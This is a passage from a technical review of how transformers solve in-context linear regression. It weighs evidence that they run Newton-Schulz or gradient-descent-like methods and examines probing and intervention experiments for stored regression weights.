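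Networks with similar errors can also differ in what they learn. When the training noise had a standard deviation of either 1 or 3, the full networks had a lower error than the diagonal ones at those two levels but a higher error at levels that did not occur in training.

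## Do standard transformers converge like Newton's method rather than gradient descent?

Researchers can read an algorithm from the weights of the linear attention networks in the last two sections. This is much harder for a standard transformer with softmax attention, MLPs and a dozen layers, so Fu and colleagues measured how fast such a network's predictions improve from layer to layer. The predictions improve far too quickly for the network to be taking one step of gradient descent per layer. The rate resembles that of a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The paper's 2023 title claimed that transformers learn "higher-order optimization methods", while its 2024 title claims only "second-order convergence rates". The evidence against plain gradient descent is strong, but the comparison can't distinguish a Newton-like method from GD++, which also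 has a second-order rate.

### How the Newton-Schulz iteration works

Write $S = X^\top X$. Least squares needs the inverse of $S$, and the Newton-Schulz iteration finds it by repeated multiplication. From a rough guess $M_0$, it computes

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \hat w_k = M_k X^\top y .$$

The error of the guess is $I - M_k S$, and each update squares it:

$$I - M_{k+1} S = (I - M_k S)^2 .$$

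If the guess is 10 per cent off along some direction, the next guess is 1 per cent off and the one after that is 0.01 per cent off.

Suppose that $S$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, that gradient descent uses a step size of 1, and that Newton-Schulz starts from $M_0 = I$. Both methods get the direction with eigenvalue 1 right immediately. In the direction with eigenvalue 0.01, each gradient step leaves 99 per cent of the remaining error, so eight steps leave $0.99^8$, or 92 per cent. Newton-Schulz starts with 99 per cent of the error, but each step squares the remaining fraction, so eight steps leave $0.99^{256}$, or 8 per cent.

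The exponent 256 is $2^8$. In general, $k$ Newton-Schulz iterations from $M_0 = \eta I$ give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient descent steps of size $\eta$, so the Newton-Schulz iterates are a subset of the gradient descent iterates. If a network's predictions match $k$ of these Newton-Schulz iterations, they also match $2^k$ gradient steps, and the second match is not additional evidence.

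The number of iterations also depends on the starting guess. Fu and colleagues used $M_0 = \alpha S$, where $\alpha$ is a small number, so that the iteration converges to the pseudoinverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The initial error along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is then $1 - \alpha\lambda^2$ instead of $1 - \eta\lambda$, which is much worse for small eigenvalues. The table continues the example with $\alpha = 1$ and gives the error left in the slow direction:

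| Steps or iterations | Gradient descent | Newton-Schulz from $I$ | Newton-Schulz from $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 85% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 92% | 8% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | under 0.01% | 90% |
| 15 | 86% | under 0.01% | 4% |

From this start, Newton-Schulz overtakes gradient descent only at the tenth iteration.

### Matching layers to steps

Fu and colleagues used the same setup as Garg and colleagues, training a GPT-2-type network with 12 layers and 8 heads per layer on noiseless problems in 20 dimensions with up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the network and trained a linear read-out for each layer.

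They compared these predictions with those of known algorithms through the similarity of errors. For one sequence, they listed a method's prediction errors after 1 example, after 2 examples, and so on up to 40. The similarity of two methods is the cosine similarity of their lists, averaged over many sequences. The best-matching number of steps for layer $\ell$ is then

$$k^*(\ell) = \arg\max_k \; \mathrm{SimE}(\text{layer } \ell,\ \text{algorithm after } k \text{ steps}).$$

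If the network and an algorithm converge at the same rate, $k^*$ should rise along a straight line. The next table gives the best matches from Fu and colleagues' similarity tables. A range means the similarity was equal across it to three decimals. The exception is gradient descent, for which they recorded only step 1 and every fiftieth step, so its early entries are rough. The last column gives the highest similarity each of the first two methods reached.

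| Layer | Newton-Schulz iterations | Conjugate gradient steps | Gradient descent steps | Peak similarity, Newton-Schulz / conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | under 50 | 0.929 / 0.937 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | under 100 | 0.923 / 0.923 |
| 5 | 8 | about 4 | under 100 | 0.927 / 0.930 |
| 6 | 10 | about 7 | 50–100 | 0.954 / 0.957 |
| 7 | 14 | 12–18 | about 200 | 0.980 / 0.982 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 24–34 | 400–1,000 | 0.988 / 0.990 |
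| 9 | 20 | 37 or more | 900 or more | 0.993 / 0.994 |

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer of the network makes about as much progress as three Newton-Schulz iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network grows multiplicatively from layer to layer, and a single late layer can equal hundreds of steps. After layer 9, both the network and Newton-Schulz are close to least squares, and the matching number of iterations stops changing.

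Conjugate gradient, in the third column, is a classical method that also takes one gradient per step. It picks the point with the lowest error on the examples among all those it could reach by combining the gradients so far. The number of conjugate gradient steps that best matches the transformer roughly doubles from layer to layer, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the transformer converges faster than conjugate gradient. However, at every layer from 3 to 9, the errors of conjugate gradient at its best-matching step are as similar to the transformer's as those of Newton-Schulz, or slightly more so. The case for Newton-Schulz therefore depends entirely on its best-matching step count growing linearly with depth.

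An error similarity above 0.9 is also weaker evidence of a match than it seems. At layers 1 and 2, the network's errors have a similarity of 0.92 with those of one Newton-Schulz iteration, even though the cosine similarity of the implied weight vectors is about zero and the network has not yet computed anything readable about the task. The errors point in similar directions because a method that always answers zero has errors equal to minus the targets, and a method in its first iteration still misses most of each target. The implied weights are more informative at these depths, and their similarity to Newton-Schulz jumps to 0.87 at layer 3.

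### Ill-conditioned data

Gradient descent is slow when the condition number is large, so Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on inputs whose covariance matrix had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1. They drew the eigenvectors at random for every sequence, so the high-variance and low-variance directions changed each time and no fixed preconditioner stored in the network's weights could even out the data.

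The transformer still solved the task. Its last layers matched about 21 Newton-Schulz iterations, as on the data with equal eigenvalues, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. Twelve layers can't run 2,000 gradient steps at one step per layer, so this rules out plain gradient descent more clearly than the first experiment did.

The count of 21 iterations is weaker evidence for Newton-Schulz. With the starting guess $\alpha S$, a condition number 100 times as large should add about 13 iterations ($2\log_2 100 \approx 13$), because the number needed grows with the base-2 logarithm of the condition number squared. The count didn't rise, probably because the reference algorithm breaks down. In both experiments its similarity to the last layer peaks at about 21 iterations and then falls, from 0.988 to 0.975 by iteration 23 on the ill-conditioned data. With fewer examples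 than dimensions, some directions have eigenvalue zero. The update there reduces to $M_{k+1} = 2M_k$, so rounding errors double at every iteration. In single precision, they start at about one part in 16 million and reach about one eighth after 21 doublings. The count may therefore show how many iterations Newton-Schulz could run before rounding errors made it inaccurate, rather than how far the network had converged.

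The middle layers avoid this problem. On the ill-conditioned data, layers 4 to 7 match about 5, 9, 13 and 18 Newton-Schulz iterations, an increase of four or five per layer instead of three. Gradient descent matches the network at least as closely if it runs for long enough. Its peak similarity is 0.978 at layer 6, after 600 to 800 steps, compared with 0.977 for Newton-Schulz. At layer 7 it is 0.984, after about 2,300 steps, compared with 0.982. This is expected if the two methods pass through nearly the same points at different speeds.

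The data are also easier than a condition number of 100 suggests. With very many examples, the eigenvalues of the data matrix would cluster at two values, and two gradient steps of sizes 1/100 and 1 would be enough. With 40 examples or fewer, the sample eigenvalues spread widely around the two values, so this shortcut fails. But a network could still use the fact that no eigenvalues lie far from the two groups. Eigenvalues spread evenly between 1 and 100 would make a harder test.

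### Other algorithms and other networks

Fu and colleagues also tried BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse curvature from successive gradients. From layer 6 to layer 11, the number of BFGS steps that best matches the transformer rises linearly, as it does for Newton-Schulz. L-BFGS, which uses only the last few updates, falls behind. They therefore claim only that transformers run "some second-order method", not Newton-Schulz specifically.

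The BFGS result doesn't strengthen the case much. A textbook theorem shows that BFGS and conjugate gradient produce exactly the same iterates on a least-squares loss if both start from the same point, BFGS uses the identity as its initial curvature estimate, and both choose the best step length each time. If one gives a straight line and the other a curve, the difference must come from step lengths, initialization or rounding, and none of these is much evidence about the transformer.

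An LSTM is an older kind of sequence model that reads its input through a fixed-size memory. One with 10 layers and 5.3 million parameters learned the task only partly, with errors about as large as those of five Newton-Schulz iterations. A read-out trained on its first layer did as well as the whole network, so its predictions didn't improve with depth. Its errors were more similar to those of online gradient descent, which updates its weights one example at a time, than to those of Newton-Schulz (0.954 versus 0.920). The transformer's errors were more similar to those of Newton-Schulz (0.991) than to those of online gradient descent (0.806).

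The LSTM also fitted recent examples better than early ones, as online gradient descent does but five Newton-Schulz iterations do not. Fu and colleagues found this difference by looking at where the errors fell, since two methods with the same average error can treat the examples quite differently. Not every deep sequence model improves across layers on this task.

The main pattern held under several changes to the transformer and the task. In networks with one head per layer, the number of Newton-Schulz steps that best matched each layer still grew roughly linearly with depth, and networks with 24 layers also converged at an accelerating rate. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the linear relation held once Newton-Schulz inverted the ridge matrix $X^\top X + \mu I$ instead of $X^\top X$. When a small neural network generated the targets, the transformer again needed far fewer layers than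 gradient descent needed steps, though its similarity to gradient descent was much lower than on linear problems.

### Could the read-outs explain the speed?

The retrained read-outs are not part of the original network. A linear read-out can't solve a regression problem by itself, since it can't multiply the query by a weight vector that differs for each sequence. But it can combine any traces of earlier predictions that a late layer's vector may still contain.

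On noiseless data with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and a step size of 1, the prediction after one gradient step recovers 0.10 of the true weight along the weak direction, and the prediction after two steps recovers 0.19. A read-out that computes ten times the second prediction minus nine times the first recovers the weight exactly, since this gives $1.9 - 0.9 = 1$ along the weak direction and $10 - 9 = 1$ along the strong one. The exact solution requires the eigenvalues to be the same in every task, but a read-out trained on many tasks can learn a combination that suits typical ones. The predictions that Fu and colleagues measured may therefore be better than any estimate the network itself uses at that depth.

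Conjugate gradient sets an approximate limit on this effect. It already chooses the best combination of the gradients so far, so a network that computed one gradient per layer could not do much better than one conjugate gradient step per layer, even with varying step sizes, momentum and an ideal read-out. The limit is approximate because conjugate gradient minimizes the error on the examples, not on new queries. Layer 6 matches about 7 conjugate gradient steps, so up to that depth a good read-out could nearly account for the speed. Layer 7 matches at least 12 steps and layer 9 at least 37, so the later layers must do more than compute one gradient each.

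Fu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from known lower bounds on gradient-based methods. These bounds apply to algorithms that access the loss one gradient at a time, and attention isn't limited in this way. The bounds therefore rule out gradient descent, momentum and conjugate gradient at one step per layer, but not GD++, whose layers also change the inputs. Fu and colleagues count the second-order rate of GD++ as support for their claim, which is fair if the claim concerns rates.

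### How much can one layer do?

Each method's estimate is a polynomial in $S$ multiplied by $X^\top y$. After $k$ steps, the polynomial's degree grows linearly with $k$ for gradient descent, but is $2^{k+1} - 1$ for Newton-Schulz started from $\alpha S$. Fu and colleagues use this exponential gap to explain the different convergence rates, and ask whether a transformer with few layers could produce such high powers of $S$.

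*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same count to linear attention. A linear attention layer multiplies query, key and value vectors, so it can at most triple the highest power already present. Starting from a symmetric matrix $A$, the network can reach $A^3$ after one layer and $A^9$ after two. Newton-Schulz reaches $A^3$ and $A^7$ after one and two iterations, and a third-order version, which cubes the error instead of squaring it, reaches $A^5$ and $A^{17}$. By this count, a linear attention layer has slightly more capacity than one Newton-Schulz iteration and less than one third-order iteration.

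Three iterations per layer, however, multiply the degree by about eight. From layer 3 to layer 9, linear attention could raise the degree by a factor of $3^6 = 729$, but 18 Newton-Schulz iterations raise it by a factor of $2^{18} = 262{,}144$. To compute the same polynomial, softmax attention and the MLPs would have to supply a further factor of about 2.7 in every layer. They could in principle, because the exponential function in softmax contains every power of the dot products, and an MLP that multiplied two entries of its input would double the degree.

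But the network doesn't have to compute the same polynomial to match the predictions, and the starting guess $\alpha S$ makes the iteration count look more impressive than it is. Let $r$ be a direction's eigenvalue divided by the largest one. With $\alpha$ scaled to the largest eigenvalue, $k$ iterations leave an error of about

$$(1 - r^2)^{2^k} \approx e^{-2^k r^2},$$

so they have learned the directions with $r$ above roughly $2^{-k/2}$. Gradient descent after $t$ steps leaves about $e^{-tr}$ and has learned the directions with $r$ above roughly $1/t$. The two cut-offs are equal when $t = 2^{k/2}$. For the Newton-Schulz matches at layers 6, 7 and 9, this gives 32, 128 and 1,024 gradient steps. The observed matches were 50 to 100, about 200, and 900 or more, which is close for such a rough estimate.

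Three iterations per layer thus multiply the equivalent number of gradient descent steps by $2^{3/2} \approx 2.8$, not eight. Linear attention can triple the polynomial degree per layer, so a stack of GD++ layers could reach the observed speed without softmax or MLPs. The best-matching number of conjugate gradient steps only doubles per layer, which supports the same conclusion. This doesn't show that the network runs GD++, but the convergence rate no longer favours Newton-Schulz over it.

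Softmax may even make numerical algorithms harder to learn. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that softmax transformers have trouble multiplying numbers precisely, which keeps them from learning these algorithms exactly. It also describes models with linear attention or gated convolutions, two architectures built only from polynomials, that were trained to perform gradient descent steps. Applied repeatedly, these models reached an error 100,000 times lower than standard transformers trained on the whole task.

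The clearest sign of a second-order method such as Newton's comes at the end of convergence, when each step doubles the number of correct digits. The transformers that Fu and colleagues trained converge more slowly after about layer 8. Fu and colleagues suggest that the error is already so small by then that training does little to make the last layers precise. Imprecise multiplication would also cause this slowdown. Either way, the data lack the stage that would best distinguish a second-order method from gradient descent.

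### Building Newton-Schulz into a transformer

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton-Schulz iterations exactly with $k + 8$ layers. Three layers prepare the starting guess, each iteration takes one layer, and five layers turn the result into a prediction. The construction never stores the matrix $M_k$ in one place. Each example's token holds its original input $x_i$ and the transformed input $m_i = M_k x_i$, and the update of the matrix becomes an update of the tokens:

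$$m_t \leftarrow 2m_t - \sum_i m_i\, (x_i^\top m_t).$$

The sum is an attention operation in which the query at position $t$ is $m_t$, and the key and value at position $i$ are $x_i$ and $m_i$. The GD++ update of the inputs has almost the same form, $x_t \leftarrow x_t - \gamma \sum_i x_i (x_i^\top x_t)$. The main difference is that a Newton-Schulz layer keeps the original inputs to use as keys, while GD++ overwrites them.

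Because each token stores only part of the matrix, the vectors need to grow only in proportion to $d$. This is consistent with an experiment in 20 dimensions, where networks with a hidden size of 32 or 64 came close to least squares and smaller ones didn't. A full $20 \times 20$ inverse has 400 entries, too many to fit into one such vector. The result would also be consistent with GD++, which needs only the inputs and one extra number per token.

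The theorem doesn't describe the trained network. With 12 layers, the construction would run four iterations, while the network matched about 20. The proof also replaces softmax with a rectifier, which sets negative scores to zero, and lets every position attend to every other. Giannou and colleagues found a construction with linear attention that needs fewer layers. It runs $T$ iterations in $3 + T$ layers, so 12 layers would give nine. They also built transformers that run Newton's method for logistic regression, using at least 11 layers per step, and there too the trained networks made faster progress per layer than the construction. The trained networks evidently use a more efficient method than any of these constructions.

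Giannou and colleagues then trained linear attention networks with one to six layers on 10-dimensional problems with 50 examples. They varied the first coordinate of a query, kept the others fixed, and plotted the prediction. Within the range of the training data, the curves lay between those of second-order and third-order Newton-Schulz after as many steps as the network had layers, as the degree count would suggest. Adding layers beyond the fourth hardly reduced the error, which they attributed to difficulties in training.

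Outside the training range, the predictions were no longer linear in the query, as they would be under every version of Newton-Schulz. A probable cause is that these networks had no attention mask, so the examples could attend to the query and the output could contain the query's square and cube. Limits on the size of the activations, which von Oswald and colleagues had used to stabilize training, could also make the predictions nonlinear. Whatever the cause, the trained networks were not running Newton-Schulz as a general method.

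### Newton-like layers under other names

Part of the dispute concerns names. Multiply the input matrix by a constant so that its largest singular value is 1, and set $\gamma = 1/3$. The GD++ update of the inputs is then

$$X - \tfrac13 X X^\top X = \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12\big(3X - X X^\top X\big).$$

The expression after the factor $\tfrac23$ is another Newton-Schulz iteration, a method for making all the singular values of a matrix equal. So GD++ already runs a Newton-Schulz iteration on the inputs while it takes gradient steps on the targets.

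Lutz and colleagues, who read the GD++ update from the weights of linear attention networks in 2025, argue that "gradient descent" is the wrong name for it. Gradient descent searches for a weight vector, but training gives the network no information that one exists, and the network only transforms data. They call the rule "a Newton-Schulz conditioning loop wrapped around direct prediction". They also proved second-order convergence for a version of the rule in which the input change is a third of its learned size and the gradient step is about half. The proof therefore covers the form of the update but not the exact constants learned in training.

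Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) give a rival account for softmax attention in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*. They trained a network with softmax attention and no MLPs on systems of 15 equations with 15 unknowns. Its error fell over the layers in a pattern unlike that of gradient descent or conjugate gradient with the same number of steps, so they looked at the weights. The matrices in each layer were close to multiples of the identity, and two numbers described them. When the researchers replaced all the weights with these numbers, the predictions stayed almost the same ($R^2$ above 0.98), and the mean squared error changed by 0.0064 on a scale where always answering zero gives 1.

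Each layer of this simplified network adds combinations of the example tokens to every token. Every example satisfies $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and any weighted sum of examples satisfies the same equation, so the layer changes the examples without changing the answer. The query's token starts as $(x_q, 0)$ and receives such sums too:

$$\Big(x_q + \sum_i c_i x_i,\ \sum_i c_i y_i\Big).$$

If the layers set the numbers $c_i$ so that the first part shrinks to zero, the second part must equal $-w^\top x_q$, the negative of the answer. The network can thus solve the problem by using the examples to cancel the query, without ever estimating $w$.

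The changes to the examples also improved their conditioning, lowering the median condition number of $XX^\top$ from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. GD++ improves conditioning in linear attention networks too, and a GD++ layer with equal step sizes for inputs and targets would be this rule without the softmax.

These networks were not standard transformers, though. Lutz and colleagues randomly rotated the examples and the input coordinates in every layer, during both training and analysis, to stop the network from relying on arbitrary coordinates. The rotations also mix the examples before the softmax, so a layer can subtract one example from another even though softmax weights are always positive. A standard transformer would need another way to subtract, such as pairs of heads with opposite signs.

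## Can the regression weights be found inside the network?

The last softmax network in the previous section can solve a regression problem without estimating the weights $w$. Textbook gradient descent and ridge regression explicitly estimate the weights and multiply the estimate by the query, so looking for a weight vector in a network's activations is one way to narrow down its method. In 2022 Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small models that read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, and recovered the least-squares weights from the later layers of a transformer. Between 2024 and 2026 several groups changed the activations directly to test whether a network uses such a vector, and in some networks the predictions changed accordingly. None of them wrote an arbitrary new weight vector into a network trained on regression with several input dimensions, which would be the most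 direct test.

### Implied, decodable and used

A network can contain a weight vector in three senses. Its predictions may imply one, which an experimenter can find by fitting a linear model to them. A probe may be able to decode one from the network's activations. Or the network may store one and compute its prediction from it, so that changing the stored vector changes the prediction to match.

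A network's outputs can imply a weight vector that cannot be decoded from its activations. In the linear attention construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the outputs imply a weight vector exactly, but no token holds it. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives a simpler case in which each input is one number and $y = wx$. After one example, a network can predict the next target as $(y_1/x_1)\,x_2$, computing $w$ on the way. It can also compute $y_1\,(x_2/x_1)$, which always gives the same prediction but uses the ratio of the inputs instead of $w$.

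The usual training task does not require the network to compute the weight vector $w$, because the loss depends only on predicted targets. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) therefore trains transformers to output $w$ itself.

A network might not use a vector even if it can be decoded from the network's activations. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which studies networks that play chess, also treats interventions as the only way to tell whether a network uses such a vector.

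### How a probe works

To train a probe, an experimenter freezes the network, runs it on many sequences and records the activations at one layer. The probe then learns to predict a quantity calculated for each sequence, such as the least-squares weights, from those activations. Its error on new sequences measures how well it can recover the quantity from that layer. A linear probe succeeds only if the quantity is close to a linear function of the activations, while an MLP probe can also recover quantities encoded nonlinearly.

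The probe is also trained, so a powerful one might learn to compute the quantity on its own. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a control task to measure how much a probe can learn this way. When probing a language model for parts of speech, for example, the experimenter also assigns each word a random tag and trains the same probe to predict those tags. The language model has never seen them, so any success should come from the probe's own training. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, a definition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses. On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

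Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe predicted random tags with 74 per cent accuracy, only 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the control's assumption that activations can't hold information about a random task. For instance, activations that identify a word also determine its random tag.

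### The probes of Akyürek and colleagues

Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on 4-dimensional regression for the least-squares weights and for the moment vector $X^\top y$, the sum of each input multiplied by its target. Both quantities change as the sequence gets longer, so they trained a separate probe for each combination of quantity, layer and number of examples.

Each probe computes

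$$\hat v = f\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\, W h_j\Big), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(s),$$

where $h_j$ is the activation vector at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, $s$ contains one learned score per position, and $f$ is either a linear map or a two-layer MLP with 512 hidden units. The scores are the same for every sequence, so the attention weights $\alpha$ show where in the sequence the probe finds its target.

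Neither target was readable from the input layer, but the moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. The MLP probe did better than the linear one on both targets, which suggests that the network encodes them nonlinearly. By contrast, Akyürek and colleagues' hand-built transformers write the weights directly into activation coordinates, where a linear probe could read them exactly.

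With few examples, the probes read mostly from the position of the latest target, $y_n$. From the fourth example on, they spread their attention evenly over the later targets. This makes sense for the weights because, without noise, four examples determine them in 4 dimensions, so every later position could hold the same weights.

The control was another transformer, trained on tasks whose weight vector always consisted of ones. This network can predict every target by summing the query's entries, without using the examples. Akyürek and colleagues then ran it on data with random weight vectors and trained the same kind of probe on its activations. The probe's errors were much higher than for the original network. The researchers called their evidence preliminary.

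### Why the result is weaker than it looks

This control changes the network, while Hewitt and Liang's changes the labels, so the two rule out different explanations. The all-ones network doesn't need to combine the examples in one place, so its activations may lack the information that a probe would need. The high error therefore shows that the original network passes on more information about the examples, but not that this information has the form of a weight vector.

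A good probe could compute the weights itself from much less processed information. Forty examples in 4 dimensions, with their targets, are 200 numbers, which would fit into one activation vector of length 512. A network that only copied the examples into one position would give an MLP probe all the information it needed to compute the weights. More plausibly, the network could store $X^\top y$ and $X^\top X$, which have 14 distinct entries between them, and the probe would then only have to solve four equations. In both cases, an MLP probe would beat a linear one, as Akyürek and colleagues found. The MLP probe would also do better if the network stored the real weights in a simple nonlinear form, for example multiplied by a factor that changed from sequence to sequence.

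A second control could help decide between these explanations. The experimenter keeps the original network, reassigns the targets to the wrong inputs in a fixed order, and trains the same probe to find the least-squares weights of this scrambled problem. A network that had computed the real weights would not need the scrambled ones, so if the probe found the scrambled weights, it would have to be solving the regression itself.

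The order in which the targets become readable doesn't identify an algorithm either. Every candidate starts from the moment vector $X^\top y$ and ends near the least-squares weights, so with any of them the moment vector would become readable before the weights.

The two targets are also closely related. For standard normal inputs and weights without noise, the best linear prediction of the least-squares weights from the moment vector explains $d/(n+d+1)$ of their variance up to $n = d$ examples and $n/(n+d+1)$ after that. In 4 dimensions this gives:

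| Examples | Variance of the weights explained by $X^\top y$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 40 | 89% |

After 40 examples, the two targets are nearly the same, so a probe that recovers one has almost recovered the other. The gap between layers 7 and 12 is most informative for sequences of about four examples, where the targets differ most.

Kantamneni and colleagues met the same problem when they trained transformers to predict the motion of a frictionless oscillator. They probed for the intermediate quantities of three numerical methods and found those of all three. The best probes explained 84 per cent of the variance for the matrix exponential and about two thirds for each of the other methods. The researchers then built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and the probes for the other two methods scored about as well on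 these as on the real network. So a probe can find the intermediate quantities of a method the network doesn't run, because they resemble those of the method it does run.

### Changing the stored weights

Kantamneni and colleagues also edited the stored weight in regression networks. They trained 25 small transformers on $y = wx$ without noise, with one to five layers and activation vectors of 2 to 32 numbers. Each network had one attention head and no layer normalization. Larger networks usually encoded $w$ linearly, while the probes could not find $w$ in any form in many small ones. A few networks encoded it as $w^2$.

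For the edit, they trained a reverse model to predict the activations from $w$ and $w^2$. They replaced the real activations with those predicted for $w = 0.5$, then divided the network's output by the query to see which weight it had applied. The edit succeeded in 4 of the 25 networks, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. In networks that encoded $w^2$, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, since both have the same square.

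The four successes are good evidence that those networks use a stored weight. The failures are harder to interpret, because a network might use $w$ in a form that the edit did not capture. The experiment also can't distinguish between the algorithms in this report. With one input dimension and no noise, a single example determines $w$. There is also only one eigenvalue, so gradient descent with the right step size finishes in one step.

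Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on 6-dimensional regression with a placeholder token at the start of every sequence. They ran a network on a sequence with examples, then copied the whole activation vector at one of the targets to the placeholder's position in a sequence that contained only a query. A 3-layer network then predicted with a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. The hidden weights came from six clusters, each centred on a different coordinate direction. If guessing means always using the average weight vector, then differences between clusters account for 0.83 of the 1.2, and knowing only the right cluster would leave an error of about 0.37. The copied vector therefore seems to contain more information about the weights than which cluster they came from.

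In an 8-layer network, the same transfer worked barely better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks approximate the least-squares solution directly and depend less on a stored summary of the task. The summary might also be spread over several layers or positions, in which case copying one vector would miss most of it. Yang and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewarded successful transfers. The 8-layer network learned to encode the task in one vector at a middle or late layer, and its predictions from ordinary sequences were about as good as before. So a network can solve these problems about as well with or without a compact summary that works in another sequence.

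Copying a whole vector shows that it contains enough information about the task, but that information could equally be a compressed version of the examples rather than a weight vector. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, came closer to editing the regression weights themselves. They trained a 16-layer transformer on noisy 6-dimensional regression with only three possible weight vectors. They averaged the activations for each task over many sequences and subtracted the overall mean, which gave one direction per task. As the model processed a sequence, its activations were close to a weighted mixture of these directions, and the mixture weights followed the probabilities of the three tasks given the examples.

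Yan and colleagues then replaced the mixture with a random one and compared the outputs with the predictions the new mixture should give. The root mean squared difference was 2.8 without the edit and 1.1 with it. About 15 per cent of the squared difference remained, so the edit controlled most but not all of the output. The edit covered only mixtures of three weight vectors that the network had seen in training, which form a triangle in a 6-dimensional space.

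A further experiment concerned weight vectors that the network had not seen. Yan and colleagues trained on three common tasks, which made up 90 per cent of the data, and many rare ones. They searched for a small set of directions, perpendicular to those of the common tasks, that mattered for the rest. The next table shows how much of the benefit of the examples the network lost when they suppressed each set of directions in layers 9 to 12:

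| Suppressed directions | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the common tasks | 84% | −1% |
| Perpendicular directions found by search | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions reduced performance on the new tasks by only about 2 per cent, so the network needs the perpendicular directions to solve new problems. A linear map could also recover statistics of the examples from these directions, and for regression the relevant statistic is the ridge solution. This is the strongest evidence so far that a transformer trained on regression both holds an estimate of new weights and depends on it, but it is indirect, because the directions may carry other information that the network needs. Yan and colleagues also subtracted more than the activations' whole component along the perpendicular directions, which probably does more damage than deleting that component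 would.

Other evidence shows only that representations and behaviour change together. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), a small transformer learned a mixture of sparse regression tasks in 16 dimensions. Early in training, the activations for different kinds of task lay close together, and the predictions resembled those of a version of the Lasso on all 16 dimensions. As the activations separated, the predictions approached those of regression on the 4 dimensions that mattered.

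The missing experiment would write a chosen vector $v$ over the network's estimate in a middle layer and check whether the prediction became $v^\top x_q$. It could also help to identify the algorithm, because the candidates respond differently to such an edit. A network that had already finished its calculation would keep $v$ in full. With noiseless examples, a network that went on to run $k$ more steps of gradient descent would end with

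$$w + (I - \eta X^\top X)^k (v - w),$$

and so would correct the edit quickly along directions with large eigenvalues and slowly along the others. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and a step size of 1, two more steps would remove the edit completely along the strong direction and leave 81 per cent of it along the weak one. Under the Newton-Schulz iteration, the next estimate depends on the approximate inverse and $X^\top y$ but not on the previous weights, so an edit to the weights before the last iteration would have no effect.

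## How do softmax attention, normalization and MLP layers change what is learned?

Most of the networks whose weights researchers have interpreted use linear attention, while language models combine softmax attention with MLPs and layer normalization. A softmax attention layer cannot take an exact gradient step on a regression problem, but a trained layer with two or more heads comes very close. MLPs and layer normalization add operations that linear attention lacks, such as division and computing nonlinear features, but there is less evidence that trained regression networks rely on these operations.

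### A single softmax head is a kernel smoother

In the hand-built linear layer, each example contributes its target times $x_i^\top x_q$, which can be negative. A softmax head whose scores are proportional to this dot product predicts

$$\hat y = \mu \sum_i p_i\, y_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\omega\, x_i^\top x_q)}{\sum_l \exp(\omega\, x_l^\top x_q)},$$

where $\mu$ scales the output and $\omega$ sets how sharply the weights respond to the dot product. ($1/\omega$ plays the role of a temperature.) At $\omega = 0$ the head averages all the targets equally. At very large $\omega$ it copies the target of the one example with the largest dot product. In between it is a kernel smoother and gives more weight to examples similar to the query.

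Because the weights $p_i$ are positive and sum to one, the average lies between the smallest and largest targets. So the prediction levels off for a query far outside the range of the examples, while the true answer keeps growing. Unlike in linear attention, $\omega$ also affects the predictions separately from $\mu$.

A single head can still solve linear regression approximately if the inputs are standard normal. With very many examples, the weighted average of the inputs $x_i$ is $\omega x_q$, so the weighted average of the targets is $\omega\, w^\top x_q$, and $\mu = 1/\omega$ gives the right answer, $w^\top x_q$. With fewer examples, $\omega$ can be neither too small nor too large. If it is small, the weights are almost uniform, and the head mostly outputs the average target, which doesn't depend on the query, multiplied by the large number $1/\omega$. If it is large, a few examples get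 most of the weight, and the head makes little use of the rest.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, give an approximate formula for the training loss that makes this compromise precise. If $\mu$ is close to $1/\omega$, the error caused by the limited number of examples is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{d\omega^2}}{n\,\omega^2},$$

which is smallest at $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$. In 5 dimensions that is 0.45, and the single-head layer that they trained had $\omega \approx 0.52$.

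### Two heads of opposite sign

A second head can remove the unwanted average. For small $\omega$, $\exp(\omega s)$ is close to $1 + \omega s$, so the attention weights are approximately

$$p_i \approx \frac1n\Big[1 + \omega\,(x_i - \bar x)^\top x_q\Big],$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input. The mean appears because the weights must sum to one, so only differences between scores matter. The head's output is then

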